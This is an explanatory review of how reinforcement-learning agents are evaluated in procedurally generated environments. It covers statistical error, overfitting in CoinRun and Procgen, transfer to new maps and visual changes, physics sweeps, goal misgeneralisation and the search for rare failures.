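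The experiment covers one algorithm and half of Procgen's games, and most of the agents were weak. They trained for a third of the standard 25 million steps in easy mode, and some of the training settings probably held them back further. Keshari extended training to 25 million steps only in Starpilot, Fruitbot and Heist, so the reversal in Miner might disappear with longer training. Six runs were too few to show that agents beat the floor in Bigfish and Bossfight.

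An agent can score above the floor and still perform poorly. The Dodgeball agents scored significantly above it, but below the 1.5 points that Cobbe and colleagues' blind policy got.

### How many environments, and how many episodes?

Even a well-chosen summary depends on which environments the generator produces. Keshari compared two network designs on Heist using three random draws from the same pool of test levels. The p-value for the difference in test scores (the probability of a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the difference would count as significant with one draw but not with another.

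Suppose that an evaluator tests one finished policy on n independently drawn environments, with m episodes in each. The standard error of the mean score, which is its typical distance from the true average, is given by

$$SE^2 = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

where B is the variance of the policy's true score between environments and W is the average variance between episodes in the same environment. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for tests of language models, with questions in place of environments and repeated answers in place of episodes.

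For example, an evaluator might have time for 1,000 episodes to test a policy that succeeds in 70% of episodes overall, with B = 0.09 and W = 0.12.

| Environments | Episodes in each | Standard error | Rough 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0955 | 0.51 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0319 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0145 | 0.67 to 0.73 |

With only 10 environments, even unlimited episodes would reduce the error only to 0.0949, because extra episodes do not reduce B/n. Using a new environment for every episode is therefore the best way to estimate the mean, provided that generating one takes little compute. CVaR needs repeated episodes in each environment. With a single episode in each, this policy would fail in about 300 of the 1,000 environments, and the worst quarter of environments would score zero whatever the policy's true success rates were.

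A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 episodes as independent. This gives a standard error of 0.0145 in every row, which is more than six times too small for the test with 10 environments. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test for language models with several questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

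Miller also recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference between their scores on each one. Generators make this easy because the same seeds give both policies the same environments. If the two policies' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference.

### Variation between training runs

The formula applies to one finished policy. A claim about a training method also has to allow for variation between training runs, because the same settings can produce policies of very different quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed an "anecdote" and lists causes of the variation, such as the network's random starting weights, the agent's exploration and small differences in how graphics processors calculate.

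If the true scores of r training runs have variance V, that variance adds V/r to the squared error. With five runs and a standard deviation of 0.05, this term is 0.0005, more than twice the 0.00021 that comes from testing a policy on 1,000 environments. More testing cannot reduce it. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) similarly found that, for simulated robots with ten training runs and ten test episodes per run, adding more episodes brought only minor gains.

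The number of runs needed to detect a difference Δ between two methods follows from a standard formula. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each method needs about

$$r = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in the later stages of language-model training, measured a σ of about 0.05. At that level, a difference of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per method, 3 points take 44 and 2 points take 99.

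Few studies come close to this. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs were typical, because training is expensive. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% confidence interval extended, on average across tasks, about 90% above and below the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten runs, the figure ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest.

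Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for calculating these intervals. It repeatedly draws runs at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. They resample the runs within each task and then combine the tasks, because the bootstrap works poorly with only a handful of runs on one task. Even so, the intervals are too narrow with only three runs per task. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also recommends the bootstrap by default, but advises checking whether the scores suit Student's t intervals, which can be tighter for the same number of runs.

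Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. This is close to the win counting of 2011, but it also accounts for random variation between training runs. When they applied it to published Procgen results, with ten runs per game, several methods had only a 50–70% chance of beating the methods they were said to improve on. UCB-DrAC, which was claimed to be better than PLR, had only a 40–50% chance of beating it.

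They advise against significance tests, partly because readers often take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Such tests gave odd results in the robot study by Gilewicz and colleagues, who formed a top group for each robot from the best method and all those not significantly worse. On one robot, where the best method solved 91.2% of levels, a method that averaged 70.3% made the top group because its five runs varied so widely, while one that averaged 90.2% with little variation did not. Gilewicz and colleagues state that membership does not show that methods are equal. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons, although with 14 methods some differences will look significant by chance.

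Researchers cannot determine which tasks or settings to include just by doing more runs. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared two well-known algorithms on different subsets of Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that which algorithm appears best also depends on the metric, the training data and how much each algorithm is tuned. It suggests using some of the available compute to try more settings, since this can remove more uncertainty than repeating the same ones with new seeds.

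## How well do trained policies handle new generated environments?

Until about 2018, researchers usually tested a deep reinforcement-learning agent, whose policy is a neural network, on the same levels it had trained on. Several groups then used generators to test agents on new levels, and found that agents with near-perfect training scores often failed on the new levels. How much the scores dropped depended heavily on how many levels the agents had trained on.

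### Mazes with random rewards

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) built a maze game in which some objects add points and others subtract them. The best possible return was 2.1 in every maze. They trained agents on 10 to 10,000 mazes and tested them on new mazes from the same generator. The table gives average returns in the simplest version of the game for the three agents that did best in training.

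| Training mazes | Training | Test | Training, random rewards | Test, random rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With ordinary rewards, the training column is the same in every row, so it can't be used to predict how an agent will do in a new maze.

The random rewards tested memorisation. In each training maze, every object had a 50% chance of switching from good to bad or the reverse. The seed fixed these switches, so a given maze always had the same rewards, and an agent could score well only by remembering individual mazes. The agents did this almost perfectly for 1,000 mazes and partly for 10,000.

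The same kind of network could therefore memorise 1,000 mazes when necessary, but generalised well from 1,000 mazes when the rewards followed a rule. Zhang and colleagues think the outcome depends on how well the network's built-in assumptions fit the task. Their agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image and so suit a game in which an object is worth the same wherever it lies. Networks without convolutions also scored 2.1 in training on 1,000 mazes, but only 1.6 on new ones.

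They also tested two safeguards that researchers often used with Atari games. "Sticky actions" make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, and random starts move the agent to a different starting point. Sticky actions can expose a program that has memorised a list of button presses. One such program, Brute, had outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. But the overfitted maze agents still scored well on their training mazes with both safeguards, although new mazes exposed the overfitting immediately. The agents responded to what was on the screen, so a small disturbance did little harm.

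Simple control tasks need far fewer training instances. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the seed, which set the starting state or the position of the goal. About 10 training seeds were enough for Acrobot, and five for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. When they added four decoy boxes, agents overfitted even with 100 seeds. CartPole agents overfitted when they saw the pole as an image, but not when they received the usual four numbers. In another task, agents uncovered a handwritten digit piece by piece and named it, and a gap between training and test performance remained after training on 10,000 images.

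### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to measure how the gap changes with the number of training levels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching an obstacle or falling into a gap. The coin is the only reward. (Because it is always at the far right, a good score does not show whether the agent has learned to seek the coin or just to run right, which researchers later tested by moving it.)

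Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps on either a set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. Some agents used a basic three-layer network, and others used a deeper one called IMPALA. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five training runs.

| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, test | IMPALA, training | IMPALA, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
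| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better on new levels than the three-layer network. With 4,000, the gap between its scores on training levels and new levels was under 2 points, compared with about 12 for the three-layer network. The three-layer network eventually closed most of its gap, but partly because its training score fell by ten points.

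Agents needed many more training levels to generalise to new mazes. In a maze game that showed the agent only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared only when the training set reached about 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on 500 levels using standard remedies for overfitting from supervised learning. Penalising large network weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, covering random patches of the screen and normalising the network's internal signals all improved the test score. Combining several of these methods helped only slightly more than using one, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these methods. This is consistent with the maze study, where added randomness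 improved test scores a little but did not stop agents from memorising.

### Procgen's learning curves

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. The others include platform games such as Ninja, shooting games such as Starpilot and Bossfight, and navigation games such as Maze and Heist. All of them give the agent a small colour image and the same set of actions. The seed controls the layout, the artwork, the positions and timing of objects, and details specific to each game. For example, it determines where the locks and keys are in Heist, and the enemy's health and order of attacks in Bossfight.

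Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps in hard mode. Agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and on new levels took as many as 10,000 levels. The researchers chose a standard training set of 500 hard levels, near the point where agents begin to generalise, to leave room for better methods to improve the results.

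Test scores rose with the number of training levels, as one would expect. More surprisingly, training scores also rose in many games once the set was large enough. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually makes the training score worse. The earlier CoinRun study has exact figures for the same pattern in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins per level:

| Training levels | Training score | Test score |
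| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |

An agent can memorise 100 levels, but memorising 1,600 is harder. With hundreds of thousands of levels, it does well by learning skills that work on all of them. Cobbe and colleagues think that the easy levels in a large set teach skills the agent needs for the hard ones. To support this, they trained PPO on a single difficult level in each of eight games. After 200 million steps, its average return was 0 in all eight, because an agent that starts by acting at random almost never reaches a reward on such a level.

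Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels. Cobbe and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the width of the IMPALA network, giving it roughly four and 16 times as many weights. Both changes improved the average test score after training on 500 levels, although some games benefited more than others. The basic three-layer network, which Atari researchers often used, barely learned. These results count against the expectation that a larger network will memorise more and generalise less, at least for networks of this size.

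Cobbe and colleagues also ran an experiment that imitated how agents usually train on Atari games. The agent played the same levels in the same order, moving on only after completing each one. In most games, it became competent at the first several levels and its score rose steadily, but the score collapsed when the levels were put in random order. The rising training score was therefore almost useless as a measure of how well the agent could play the game.

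### Why deterministic games still produce a gap

Procgen's games are deterministic, so an agent can memorise its training levels. On a level it has seen many times, it can get a perfect score by recognising the level and repeating the actions that worked. A more general skill would earn no extra reward there, so training does not favour it over memorisation.

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. It can learn to read every map in the training zoos correctly, so using the map always seems better there. Suppose it reads only 80% of new maps correctly. It would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows, but it will never learn to do so from more training in the old zoos, because the map works perfectly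 there.

They express this in terms of probability. Let D be everything the agent could have observed in training, and let P(M | D) be the probability, given D, that M is the true environment. The expected return of a policy π in the test is then

$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where J_M(π) is the policy's return if M is the true environment. An episode on a new level is therefore like one in which somebody has secretly picked one of the environments that fit the training data, which is why the uncertainty acts like a hidden parameter. The formula assumes that the probabilities before training were right, which nobody can guarantee for a real task, but the argument about the zookeeper does not depend on their exact values.

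This account suggests two ways to improve a policy. Training on more levels or using a better network can help the agent interpret new levels more accurately, as in the CoinRun and Procgen experiments. The agent can also learn to act sensibly when it may have misinterpreted a level. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with LEEP, which trains a group of policies and uses them to approximate the best policy under uncertainty. LEEP scored significantly higher than standard methods on new levels in several Procgen games.

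### The 2020 contest and later Procgen results

The 2020 Procgen contest compared many methods under the same limits. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* that 545 people registered and ten teams reached the final, where each method had two hours on one graphics processor to learn each of 20 games, including four hidden ones. The organisers ran one track with 200 training levels per game and another with unlimited levels. They tested each policy on 1,000 random levels and rescaled the scores so that 1 is roughly the maximum.

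| Entry | Main algorithm | Score, 200 levels | Score, unlimited levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRI (1st with 200 levels) | Phasic Policy Gradient | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| MSRL (2nd with 200 levels) | PPO | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Organisers' baseline | PPO | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The winner used Phasic Policy Gradient, an extension of PPO that partly separates learning to act from learning to predict rewards. The winner also shifted the training images at random and rescaled the rewards. The second-placed team kept basic PPO but penalised large weights and searched extensively for good settings, including the size of the network. These changes achieved about four-fifths of the winner's improvement over the baseline.

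Altering the training images helped the winner but not the second-placed team. Mohanty and colleagues counted only the best of each entry's three runs, so the scores are somewhat higher than a typical run would achieve.

The team Gamma, which finished fifth with 200 levels, ran into the problem that Ghosh and colleagues describe. Its agent could get stuck in one place when it always took the most likely action, but the team thought fully random sampling led to too many early deaths. It settled on sampling with less randomness, which improved the scores in every game.

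Researchers still use Procgen, but the results from 2025 and 2026 do not give a single best score because the studies measure different things. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows the usual easy-mode protocol, so it tests its agents mostly on new levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) also tests on new levels, but it uses a million recorded steps per game to train a world model, a neural network that simulates the game, instead of having its agents learn by playing the game itself. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports competitive results with a family of algorithms very different from PPO.

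*Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) trains on 100 easy and 100 hard levels and reports its main results on those same 200 levels. A high score therefore shows that the agent learned its training levels well, but the maze study found that an agent can do this and still be almost unable to play new ones.

Ordinary PPO still overfits some of the games. Keshari's agents did no better than chance on new levels of Heist. In Fruitbot, their rescaled scores after 25 million steps were 0.84 in training and 0.66 on new levels.

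### Levels from a different source

In all these tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) also tested agents on levels designed by people. The researchers used four arcade-style games, each with five hand-designed levels, and wrote a generator for each game with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1.

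Agents trained only on hand-designed levels did poorly on levels they had not seen. In Zelda, where the agent has to find a key and escape from a dungeon, an agent trained on one level scored about 7 out of 8 on that level but did roughly as badly as random play on the other four. An agent trained on four of the levels scored 1.9 out of 8 on the fifth.

Generated levels helped, but how far the skills carried over varied by game:

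- **Zelda.** Agents trained on the hardest generated levels scored 4.4 out of 6.9 on new levels from the generator, but between −0.3 and 2.5 on the hand-designed levels, where the maximum was 8 or 10.
- **Frogs**, a road-and-river crossing game. The best agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the hand-designed ones.
- **Solarfox**, a game about collecting gems. Agents earned 63% of the maximum score on the hardest generated levels and between 45% and 76% on the hand-designed ones, though this result comes from a single training run.

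To find out why, Justesen and colleagues compared the layouts statistically. One hand-designed Frogs level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. They could not fully explain the failures on the other four levels.

The Frogs agents learned only because the generator adjusted the difficulty for them. It started with the easiest levels, then raised the difficulty by 0.01 after each win and lowered it by 0.01 after each loss. Agents that trained only at the highest difficulty never won. The same approach led to worse results in Boulderdash, a digging game, where agents never got past a difficulty of about 0.2. They scored 4.9 on the hardest levels, compared with 8.3 for agents that had trained only at the highest difficulty.

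### Four map generators for a robot

*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) makes a more systematic comparison. The researchers trained four policies to drive a simulated wheeled robot to a goal using a laser scanner, each on maps from a different generator. The generators produce open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of irregular passages, and layouts assembled from tiles. The tile generator is the most varied, because it combines open areas, corridors and loose obstacles. A fifth policy trained on all four types. The table gives the percentage of successful runs on 1,000 new maps of each type, averaged over three training runs.

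| Trained on | Open | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Average on the unfamiliar types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 34.5 |
| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 64.0 |
| Passages | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 75.0 |
| Tiles | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 83.7 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | None unfamiliar |

A policy trained on open maps almost never got through a maze, because it drove straight towards the goal and hit a wall. A policy trained on mazes transferred much better to open maps, but it had learned to move at a speed that suited corridors. Without walls nearby, it sometimes overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. The policy trained on the varied tile maps did best on unfamiliar types, better than the one trained on mazes, the hardest type.

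The policy trained on all four types matched or came close to each specialist on that specialist's own maps. It did so with only about a quarter as much practice on each type, since all five policies had the same total amount of training. Jestel and colleagues conclude that training on several generators is essential for generalisation. The combined policy's average of 91.5% does not test this directly, because it had trained on all four types. A stronger test would be to train a policy on three generators and evaluate it on the fourth.

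Some failures in mazes had little to do with unfamiliar maps. Even the maze specialist failed a quarter of the time, because a policy that reacts only to recent laser readings can't plan its way out of a dead end. In a second experiment, Jestel and colleagues trained policies on all four map types and gave some of them directions to the next few points on a planned route. The directions raised success in mazes from 70.3% to 98.8%, while giving the policy a memory instead raised it to 81.0%. More varied training would probably not have made up for the missing information.

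They also put some of the policies on a real robot without further training. The policy trained on all four types reached its goal in a cluttered room containing traffic cones and footballs, objects it had never encountered in simulation. In a maze-like course, it drove into the same dead end twice and failed. The policy with a memory entered that dead end once and then found the goal. They describe individual runs, not success rates, so this is weak evidence of how reliable the policies are on a real robot.

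### Training without noise

The robot results suggest that training should include whatever the agent will face in the test, but in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found exceptions. They built simple grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, then produced 60 variants. In many of these, they added small random numbers to the probabilities of moving from one state to another, then rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. As a result, a ghost in Pac-Man could occasionally jump to a place that no legal move would reach.

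For each noisy game, Bono and colleagues trained some agents in that game and others in the original, then tested both in the noisy version. The agents trained without noise often did better. The researchers compare this to learning tennis indoors before playing in the wind. They found the same effect in some games where they changed the behaviour of the ghosts or the opponent's paddle instead of adding noise.

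The agents trained in the noisy game must have fallen short of the best possible policy for it, because no other policy could have beaten that one there. Noise probably made good actions harder to identify in the 1,000 training episodes. The progressively harder Frogs levels may have helped for a similar reason, by letting agents learn the basics under easier conditions.

In one Pac-Man layout, agents trained in the noisy game did better than agents trained without noise, and the two groups had tried very different combinations of states and actions. Across the Pac-Man and Pong variants, these combinations overlapped more when the agents trained without noise did better. This fits the idea that an agent can learn in a simpler environment as long as it still encounters the situations that matter in the test.

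The main experiments used Q-learning and Sarsa with tables that store a separate value for each state and action. Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning or to real environments. Agents that use such tables also cannot apply what they learn in one state to another, so these experiments provide little evidence about agents that have to recognise new layouts on a screen.

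## Which variations make a policy fail, and how are they found?

A policy's average score over a generator can fall without it being clear which parameter is responsible. The simplest way to find out is a sweep, in which the researcher changes one parameter at a time and leaves the rest at their defaults. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses a typical design for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. It multiplies the robot's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, one at a time, by factors from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, with five seeds at each setting.

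### Changing only what the agent sees

In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) carried out the most detailed sweep of visual changes. They wrote a side-scrolling platform game with 93 adjustable parameters, including the background, the lighting and the look of the player's character. The agent sees one colour image at a time and chooses among eight combinations of left, right and jump. It succeeds if it travels 490 units, close to the distance covered in a perfect run, before time runs out.

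The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test versions. The versions in each pair have the same physics and rewards and differ in one visual parameter. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard PPO agent ten times on each pair, for 25 million steps per run, and tested it on both versions throughout training. The table gives average success rates for the six types of change.

| What changes | Pairs | Success, training version | Success, test version | Drop in distance travelled |
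| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look of the player's character | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Distracting figures | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Colour of the level layout | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

The averages hide large differences within each type. Twenty-seven kinds of extra character on the screen did no harm, but seven shapes identical to the player's own cut the success rate from 0.75 to 0.06. Agents trained on a black background had a success rate of 0.90 in training but 0.01 when tested on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds. For agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds, the rate fell only from 0.80 to 0.65 on the same three new colours. Three training colours seem to have been enough for them to learn that the background colour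 doesn't matter.

Because the physics and rewards are the same in both versions, any loss must come from how the agent responds to the new images. This is harder to establish in Procgen, where a new level usually changes the artwork and the layout together. Cherepanov and colleagues make the argument precise by showing that a purely visual change is equivalent to a change of policy in the original game. Let s be the true state of the game, o the image on the screen, and O_ξ(o | s) the probability that the game draws image o in state s under the visual settings ξ. For an agent without memory, the probability of taking action a in state s is then

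$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

In an invented example, an agent is one step away from a gap. It jumps with probability 0.95 against a black background but only 0.4 against a noisy one, because the same position produces a different image. The background doesn't change the gap's width or the effect of jumping. With the noisy background, the agent will therefore have the same return, distance and success rate as a different agent that plays the black-background game and jumps with probability 0.4 at this point, since these measures depend only on the states and actions.

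### When the return hides a failure to finish

In this game, the agent earns reward for covering new ground and loses reward for jumping, for standing still and for each step. A fixed policy that always moves right and jumps finished 59% of its runs, with an average return of about −5,000. A random policy never finished but had a higher return, about −3,900, so ranking the two by return would put it first.

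Replacing one background photograph with another lowered the trained agents' return by 170 points and their success rate from 0.94 to 0.85. Changing the level layout from cyan to red lowered the return slightly less, by 161 points, but the success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.32. The agents still covered most of the course and collected most of the reward, but usually stopped short of the finish. A researcher who saw only the returns would think the two changes were about equally harmful.

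The ranking of the six types is less reliable than the individual failures. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot sweep with the same kind of PPO agent, deliberately mixing mild and severe cases, and one type has only a single pair. They say other agents may produce a different order. They also recorded each run's highest score at any point in training, to see how well the agent could do in principle. This inflates the test scores, so a score of 0.6 may overstate how well the finished policy would do, but a score near zero is still strong evidence of failure.

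Training on altered images helped with some changes more than others. When the researchers covered random patches of the training images with blocks of colour, success rose from 0.06 to 0.34 in tests with seven identical shapes, but only from 0.01 to 0.03 in tests with all hues shifted by 180 degrees. Cropping and resizing the training images prevented the agent from learning even the training version, probably because the agent has to judge distances from positions on the screen.

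### Changing the physics

CARL, the collection of adjustable tasks described earlier, does the same for physics. It has 145 parameters, and 99% of them affect the dynamics. Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the default version of Pendulum, a task that researchers had considered solved for years. They then multiplied each parameter in turn by factors from 0.1 to 2.2, in steps of 0.1, and ran ten test episodes at each value.

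The agent coped with every change to the range of starting angles and speeds, but did badly at several values of gravity, pendulum length, maximum speed and the time between its decisions. The task was hard when the maximum speed was below 0.7 times its default, and abruptly became easy above that. A test at only two or three values could easily miss such a threshold. Length had a more gradual effect, and the agent did badly with both very short and very long pendulums.

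A low score in a sweep like this does not always mean that the policy is at fault. Benjamins and colleagues note that some settings lower the best achievable return and that extreme ones may make the task impossible. Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL*, also using CARL, avoid most of this problem by comparing the agent with a policy that is told the true parameter values. Their agent has to estimate the values from its recent observations and actions. They report the worst result over all the test environments:

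$$\text{robustness gap} = \max_c \frac{J^*(c) - J_\pi(c)}{|J^*(c)|}$$

where J*(c) is the informed policy's average return with parameter values c, and J_π(c) is the agent's. A gap of 0.5 means that in the worst environment the agent fell short by half of the informed policy's return. The gap can exceed 1, especially in tasks such as Pendulum, where returns are negative. The table shows the gaps for an agent that estimates the parameters with a recurrent network, after training on 300 combinations of values.

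| Task | First parameter alone | Second parameter alone | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Gravity: 0.72 | Length: 0.84 | 1.24 |
| Lunar Lander | Vertical gravity: 0.37 | Horizontal gravity: 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Acrobot | Mass of first link: 0.32 | Length of first link: 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mountain Car | Gravity: 0.15 | Push force: 0.22 | 0.17 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso mass: 0.08 | Friction: 0.04 | 0.18 |

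In HalfCheetah, varying both parameters lowered performance by more than the sum of the two separate losses, but in Acrobot it lowered performance no more than varying the length alone. The effect of a combination therefore can't be inferred from single-parameter sweeps, but testing every combination quickly requires many more tests. The Walker2d sweep covers 41 settings, whereas a full grid of the same values would have 11⁴ = 14,641.

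Which parameter hurts performance most also depends on the agent. In Lunar Lander, a large network without memory had a gap of 0.18 for vertical gravity and 1.47 for horizontal gravity, while the recurrent network had a slightly larger gap for vertical gravity. But Budhraja and colleagues measure only the performance lost by not knowing the parameters, so the gap would be zero if low friction made the agent fall over under both policies.

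### Suites that disturb every part of the task

Besides wrong physics, a robot may have noisy sensors or motors that do not carry out the policy's commands exactly. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks in which a researcher can disturb the agent's observations, its rewards, its actions or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random or chosen to do harm, and it can occur at every step, at intervals or once per episode. The researcher can apply it during both training and testing or only during testing.

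Gu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of a PPO agent in HalfCheetah. Its reward fell quickly as the noise increased, especially if the agent had trained without noise. Methods designed for robustness had trouble too. OMPO, for example, did significantly worse in Ant, a four-legged robot task, when gravity and wind varied, and in Hopper when the lengths of the robot's torso and foot varied.

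In another experiment, a language model chose the disturbance. At intervals, the model received a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and returned a false state for the agent to act on. This lowered a PPO agent's reward in Ant more than random noise from the same range (0.2 to 0.8) did. Attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. Testing with random noise may therefore overstate how well a policy withstands disturbances of the same size that happen to come at a bad moment.

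*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 17 algorithms designed for robustness and 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance. On average, these algorithms did better than standard ones, but both groups did markedly worse as the disturbances grew. Algorithms did not reliably do best on the type of disturbance they were designed for, so a method presented as robust to changes in physics, for example, still needs testing on them.

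### The coin that moved

All these sweeps can only vary features that someone has made adjustable. In the original CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on that version and then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

The agents still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares the hypothesis that the agent is pursuing some reward function with the hypothesis that it is following a policy that does not optimise anything. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the first hypothesis makes its behaviour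 in the test more probable but the agent earns little of the intended reward.

The original generator could not reveal this, however many levels it produced. The coin was at the right-hand end in every environment in Θ, so "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both earned full reward in training and in any ordinary test. The levels varied enough to teach the agent to run and jump well, which made the failure harder to notice.

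Success rates can also be misleading here, because a coin in the middle of a level often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent got the moved coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that this small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it slightly less often, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

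A small change to the generator largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to go for it, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin only in the rightmost 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level during testing.

The same failure occurred in other Procgen games:

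- **Maze with a fixed goal.** Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. In contrast to CoinRun, modest variation did not cure this. Agents went on using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area in training.
- **Maze with two cues.** Agents trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so they had learned the colour rather than the shape.
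- **Keys and chests.** The agent earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When test levels had twice as many keys as chests, agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

The second example is less clearly a failure, because nothing in training indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered. A designer who cares which one the agent follows has to include training levels in which the two don't appear together.

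### Searching for rare failures

Even if the generator can produce the right kind of environment, a random test may not include it. If a policy fails independently with probability p in each environment drawn from the generator, the chance that n draws miss every failure is

$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a policy fails in a fraction p of environments, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. When p = 0.01, 100 draws find no failures 37% of the time, and 300 draws find none 5% of the time. A policy that fails in one environment in 10,000 would need about 30,000 draws. Conditional value at risk does not help find these rare failures, because it only averages the worst environments among those tested.

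Single-parameter sweeps can also miss these failures. Suppose a robot falls only when the wind and its payload are both in the top tenth of their ranges. If the two vary independently, this combination occurs in 1% of environments. A sweep that varies the wind with a normal payload, then the payload with a normal wind, will never produce it.

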